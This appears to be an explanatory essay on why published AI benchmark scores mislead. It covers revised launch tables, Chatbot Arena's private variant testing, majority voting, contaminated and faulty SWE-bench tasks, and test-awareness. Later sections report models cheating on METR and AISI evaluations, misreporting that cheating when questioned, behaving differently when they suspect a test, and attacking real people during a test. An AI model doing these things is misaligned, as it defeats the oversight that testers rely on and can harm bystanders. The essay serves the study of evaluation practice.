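| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (recent flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

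The largest change was a drop in the mathematics score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable briefly doubled from about 10 points to 20. By 5 September, OpenAI's page had restored Fable's score to 87.8%. The percentages on this benchmark all fit a set of 41 problems, so the drop would amount to four problems.

OpenAI described the changes as fixes and told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. A difference of four problems out of 41 could be ordinary variation between runs. But OpenAI did not explain in its statement why it had replaced Fable's score or why it later restored the original. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and those scores would not vary with OpenAI's own runs.

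OpenAI has given two accounts of Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. In a note in the later announcement, it instead attributed a score of 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which it said real customers would not face. The table shows 5.5%, and the 11.5% appears only in the note. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one.

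Other revisions helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. On the coding test Terminal-Bench, Astra gained only 0.2 points. The software vendor Vellum copied an earlier version of the table, which listed Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% and Opus 5 at 52.3%. OpenAI later raised those scores to 44.5% and 52.6%.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results with OpenAI's preferred harness show 98.6% at "max" reasoning effort and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort level would explain the change. That rule can inflate scores slightly even when effort makes no difference. If six runs vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 2.5 points above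 that average.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so helps their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score. That would have let readers tell a corrected mistake from a more flattering run without comparing archived pages.

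### Claims that a rerun does not test

A developer's scores can be reproducible and still give too favorable an impression of its model. CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek reported for its V4 Pro model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI selected, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

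CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek did badly. But it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, and it built the PortBench test itself, which outsiders cannot rerun. It also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI did agree with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. However, it found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whereas Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

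Most published scores can't be checked against a second party's results. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had results from only one party, either a developer or an outsider. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any outside evaluation. Only eight reran the competing models under one set-up, while 22 copied some or all of their competitors' scores from other reports, so differences between models could partly reflect differences in testing.

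Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task in many steps, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A different harness can also move a score on agentic benchmarks by more than 10 points.

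## How can a correctly measured score still give a false picture?

A developer can publish only accurate scores and still mislead readers, because it chooses which version of a model to enter, which results to publish and which rivals' results to compare them with. Outsiders who rerun the test may confirm the score without learning about those choices. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. It opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena.

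### How Chatbot Arena works

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a strength, θ, such that:

P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

Arena score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

A model rated 400 points above another should win ten votes for every one it loses, while a model rated 10 points above should win only 51.4% of the votes. The method accounts for each opponent's strength, so Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

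Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Once a model has enough votes, Arena sends its rating privately to the developer and takes the model down. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer with ten candidates can test them all and release the one with the highest rating, and the public will not see the other nine ratings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers used this option. They analysed two million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they also collected thousands of match-ups from the site, in which they asked the codenamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and university laboratories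 had none. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and another company might have had the most models in a different three months.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which builds and sells models that compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals' models.

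### What a developer gains by picking the best of 27

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating contains random error of the same typical size. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of being rated more than two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one gets such a rating is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be 2.0 standard deviations above the truth. Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln N), which overestimates when N is this small and gives 2.6 here.

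The standard deviation of a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models is about 347/√n points. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 13 points by luck. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's 2026 rules, the gain would be about 22 points. A 13-point gain corresponds to fewer than two extra votes per hundred, but scores on the leaderboard are close enough for that to change a model's rank.

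Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose between two noisy ratings will still choose the higher one.

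The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. An early version of the paper simulated a gain of about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley-Terry model, and that the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers had chosen. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants. Singh and colleagues now simulate votes rather than ratings and report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants.

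Most of the remaining difference comes from what each side simulated. LMArena's variants were identical, while those of Singh and colleagues differed in quality, as real candidates do. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement adds an error of 6.3, the best of 27 should score about 42 points above the average variant:

2.0 × √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 42 points

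But only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 38 reflect a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena therefore has a good case that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark ought to help developers find one. The gain is still unfair to a competitor that tests only one candidate. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing many of them and publishing only the best.

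The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from before release with 3,000 from afterwards, a 13-point error would fall to about 6 points. The rating is therefore least reliable at launch, when it gets the most publicity.

Private testing makes this problem worse, but any ranking has it to some degree. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top-ranked model's score probably reflects good luck as well as ability, even if every developer entered only one model and nobody had seen the questions beforehand.

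### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from Arena what its voters ask and which answers they like. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

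LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the researchers' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the split is fair. One Google model took part in 34% of match-ups on its busiest day in the sample, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded about 3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

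To test whether Arena data were useful, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

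LMArena objected that a language model, rather than human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. If the improvement did carry over, it would add about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than any developer could gain by luck. It is legitimate for developers to learn what users want, but a higher rating may then mean only that a model suits Arena's visitors, who Singh and colleagues suspect are disproportionately software developers.

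Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to nearly 90% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. If visitors' questions change after a model stops appearing, its old results no longer show how it would do against current models. In a simulation with four invented models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the others. The simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't establish that this has happened to Arena's.

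### What Arena has changed

LMArena rejected the charge that it had kept its testing policy secret or favoured large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It had published its rules in March 2024, and the passage that the software developer Willison (2024) quoted at the time allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants of a model, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

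In an earlier response, the site had stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed because this did not address the main complaint, which was that a developer could see all the scores before choosing which model to release.

Arena has since adopted some of the paper's five recommendations, but not the most important one.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
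|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena still sends these scores only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; developers may test several if Arena has capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters according to how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, and Arena gives less weight to match-ups that occur often |
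| List all retired models | Public list since June 2025 |

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began to mark a model's rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label replaced this one in September 2025 and covers every model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The new label indicates that a rating may fall, but it does not show how many candidates the developer chose from.

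The May 2025 policy promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but that improvement may have been temporary, since Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only a fraction of the data collected on the site. Private testing remains common. By its second anniversary in 2025, the site had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests, according to LMArena's *Two Year Celebration*. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

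### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta let people download. Meta's announcement stated that the score was for the experimental version, but Willison missed this when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and had to correct himself.

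Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's match-ups. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Arena ranked the downloadable version well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported.

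Arena did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental", as even heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. The rating was accurate for the model that people had voted on, yet even an expert reading the announcement took it for a rating of the product. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun later admitted that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This suggests that the practice went beyond Arena.

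Arena now requires a developer that wants a rating before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Sixty-four attempts against one

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart comparing its new Grok 3 models with OpenAI's on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures. For the scores in the "64 attempts" column, a model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer counts. xAI's highest scores came from this method.

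| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | not in the comparison |

With 64 attempts, both Grok models beat o3-mini's single attempt. With one attempt each, both lost to it.

Voting helps because a model's mistakes tend to vary more than its correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and divides the rest of its attempts equally among six wrong answers. A single attempt will probably fail. In 64 attempts, the model will give the right answer about 26 times and each wrong one about 6 times, so the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. The resulting score is a real achievement, but it takes 64 answers per question, and few customers would pay for that.

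Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Tech Edition (2025) notes that OpenAI's charts had mostly compared its own models with each other. An outside researcher then drew a fuller chart that showed nearly every model's score with 64 attempts. This allowed a fair comparison, since either method is fair if it is used for every model.

The closest recent equivalent is a system that coordinates several copies of a model before it answers. In March 2026 Arena added Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent to its text leaderboard, where it competes with models that work alone. Readers can tell from the name that it uses several copies, but not how much more computation it needs.

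### Unequal computation and tools

A comparison can also be unequal when each model makes only one attempt, because reasoning effort alone has a large effect on scores. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. A company could make a rival look much worse by running it at a lower setting and still report a correctly measured score.

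Tools have similar effects. Since March 2026, Arena's coding leaderboard has included several OpenAI models running in Codex, the company's coding software, alongside models without it. Arena marks these entries "codex-harness" so readers can account for the difference. People often drop such labels when they copy a score into a launch table or headline, as happened with Astra's 99.9%.

Giving every model the same conditions is harder than it seems. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game from scratch after every move. When OpenAI turned on the two features behind Astra's 99.9%, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces).

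The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, using the same procedure for both companies' models would have put OpenAI's at a disadvantage.

Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from a different set of games than the 38.3% score. Comparing the two makes it look as if OpenAI's settings improved the score almost fivefold, but on the same games they roughly tripled it.

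### Choosing which benchmarks to print

If two models are equally good, each should lead on about ten of twenty benchmarks. If a developer publishes only the ten on which its model leads, that model will look better than the other, and outsiders who rerun those ten tests will confirm the scores. *GardenBench* (2026) warns that the usual way of announcing models makes this possible, because developers choose the benchmarks and don't have to disclose weaker results.

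OpenAI's use of ARC-AGI-3 is a possible example. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The blog post *'Memorization King' AI, Scores 0.43 on Unfamiliar Games?* (2026) quotes a complaint about GPT-5.5 from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers: "No ARC-AGI-3 scores". A few months later, OpenAI featured the benchmark in its launch table for Astra. The earlier omission may be innocent, since ARC Prize runs the official test and OpenAI may not have had a score in time. But a reader who relied on launch tables would have seen the benchmark only once OpenAI's model did well on it.

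In CAISI's assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked several months more advanced on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. This assessment is stronger evidence because CAISI had fixed its own list of benchmarks beforehand.

Some subjects rarely appear in announcements. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of 56 benchmarks developers had used in eleven releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases included a version of MMLU, but only three included any of the sampled tests for social bias. All three used the same one, and two included no other bias test. Developers may have run others privately or used tests outside the sample, but buyers who wanted to compare models on bias had few published results to use.

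Developers sometimes publish comparisons that don't flatter them. When xAI launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, its table covered ten benchmarks, and competitors had the best score on seven of them. *The table was honest*, a 2026 blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, reports that its writer expected cherry-picking and found none. For each rival, xAI used the best score published by the rival or anyone else. This was generous, but it meant that scores in the same row might come from tests run under different conditions.

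*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a broader study, also found little sign of a problem. It estimated models' general ability twice, first from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and then from ten that they had not. If developers were tuning their models for the reported benchmarks, or publishing only their good results, the first estimate should be higher. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the study counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published a score on it, so it could have detected widespread tuning for popular tests but would probably miss a company that left one bad result out of an announcement.

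Readers can partly protect themselves by giving more weight to benchmarks that several competitors report. A company can't easily drop such a test when its model does badly, because readers will notice the gap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used this rule to choose which tests to examine. It collected the headline benchmarks from five 2026 releases, by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, and kept only those that appeared in at least two.

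## What can a benchmark score not show, whoever measured it?

A tester with no stake in the result has no reason to publish the best of 27 variants, run a rival at a lower setting or leave out a weak score, but can be misled as easily as a tester with a stake by errors that come from the test itself or from how models behave while taking it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, adopted the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard and ran every model in the same harness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks were broken, a problem that using the same harness for every model does not fix.

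### Validity

A benchmark is valid if high scores on it are good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. The makers of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, offered it as a test of informal reasoning. But a model also has to understand the wording and get the arithmetic right, so a wrong answer may have little to do with reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want a clearer case for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

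GSM8K is the worked example in a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept those that presented a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper kept, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

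Most of the benchmarks' makers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were open to dispute, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to obtain. Such data can leave unintended gaps. For example, students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle harder numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers included statistical tests or margins of error, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

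These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. It shows that many benchmark makers have given readers little help in interpreting scores, but not how many scores are misleading, because a poorly documented benchmark can still be a good one.

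### Contaminated and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code, and people post and discuss popular benchmarks online. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those they thought flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

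One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, over 15 turns, to draw out details that they could only have memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task's description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI's example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker, because the lines Claude quoted were ones that the fix deleted. Those lines had already been in the project's public code, so Claude could have learned them without training on the solution.

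OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so it's hard to say how many points contamination added. It found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description never explicitly asked for, and the model recalled the setting by name in its written reasoning. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, though the model may have solved some of them by guessing.

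OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were faulty, which made the tasks look impossible. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct fixes that differed from the original in details such as a function's name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for changes that the description didn't mention. One task described a single problem, but its tests also covered two others that programmers had fixed at the same time.

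The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If the other 418 were sound and nobody could solve the faulty ones, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so leading models would have had almost no room left to improve, and a model that scored much above 84% would probably have done so by remembering answers or guessing.

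A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Faulty tasks lower the ceiling and so bring saturation on earlier, but benchmarks with sound tasks also become saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and a company can gain by retiring a test on which its rivals do well. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place because it had found much less contamination there, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later when it audited the tasks. The retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis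 had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason, which makes that timing look less suspicious. It had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. This trail would include audit results, the unstated requirements that tests enforce, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could leave out the 82 faulty tasks.

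An audit trail would be less help against tuning. Suppose a developer tries twenty training methods and keeps the one that scores best on a benchmark. No benchmark question has entered the training data, but the chosen method may suit that benchmark better than it suits similar work elsewhere, and part of its lead will be luck. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same popular test, the effect over time is much like contamination. A search for leaked answers won't detect this tuning. Held-out questions stop a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but a model tuned to a style of question will still do well on secret questions in that style.

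### Models that cheat

Long tasks give a model more ways to get a passing mark without doing the work. In June 2026 this undermined one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the "50% time horizon" published by the evaluator METR.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

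P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

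METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
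| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when METR applied its usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those runs as successes makes the model's time horizon more than twenty times as long.

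The right figure depends on what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat, which nobody observed. The usual rule understates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and the generous rule overstates it if it could not have solved them. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

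An honest model with similar abilities might also have been hard to measure, because the time horizon saturates too. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, up from 14.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports on cheating in the institute's own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and rules limit what it may attack and how. All five models broke those limits in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude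 Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Chance could move a rate based on 475 runs by about 3 points either way, so these results can't reliably rank the three OpenAI models.

AISI used another language model to flag the cheating, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed cases. The rates also include failed attempts. AISI staff read the records of its published capability tests, and as far as they know, no cheating inflated the scores. Faulty tasks can also lead to cheating. One of the most persistent attempts came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible.

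Testers can't rely on models' accounts of what they did. When AISI questioned the models, their answers did not consistently disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Someone therefore has to check the records, which takes time that testers may not have. METR's full process usually takes at least one to two weeks, while some testers say they now get far less time with each model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

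### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's behaviour, such as whether it follows safety rules, are informative only if the model behaves much the same way in ordinary use. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone having planned it, whereas Volkswagen's cars needed special software to recognise an emissions test. AISI reported that models could reliably tell its tests of their behaviour from ordinary use when it prompted them to.

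In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not measure how often the test gave a false result.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to that. In one audit of Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that inspect a model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these numbers from Anthropic's system card and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed,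 or in which direction. Internal tools are necessary because models don't always write their suspicions down. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a newer model's score may depend heavily on how obviously artificial the test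 looks.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

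### From a score to a judgement

Anyone who uses a score to call a model useful or dangerous has to judge how closely the test resembles the work or attack they have in mind. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour time horizon could not necessarily do an employee's eight-hour day of work. Its tasks cover only a few fields, and the people it timed had no more background knowledge than a new hire. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. People can disagree about how much to discount a score for these differences, and a company selling the model will tend to discount it only a little.

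A company may prefer a test that understates its model's abilities when the result is used to judge how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework. Tests that reject correct fixes could therefore help to keep a model's risk rating down.

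METR had to make such a judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable time horizon. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the field in software and research tasks. The model's open misbehaviour also reassured METR somewhat, because OpenAI had been able to detect it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

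Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and newer models better behaved, but they now disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the better behavior, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic sells the newer models and would benefit if the explanation were better training. That interest could bias its explanation more easily than the scores, because rerunning the same test would only reproduce an improvement both sides already accept, without showing what caused it.

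## How reliable are published figures for training compute?

For most leading models, the published figure for training compute is an outsider's estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of three, ten or more. The developer knows the true figure but seldom releases it. Errors that large would make a benchmark score useless, but they matter less for compute because it has grown so fast. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error equals only about eight months of growth.

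Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, so it gives a rough idea of a model's ability before anyone tests it. Analysts also use it to compare companies and countries and to estimate what training costs. Lawmakers in Europe and California use it to decide which models need extra oversight.

### Who discloses compute

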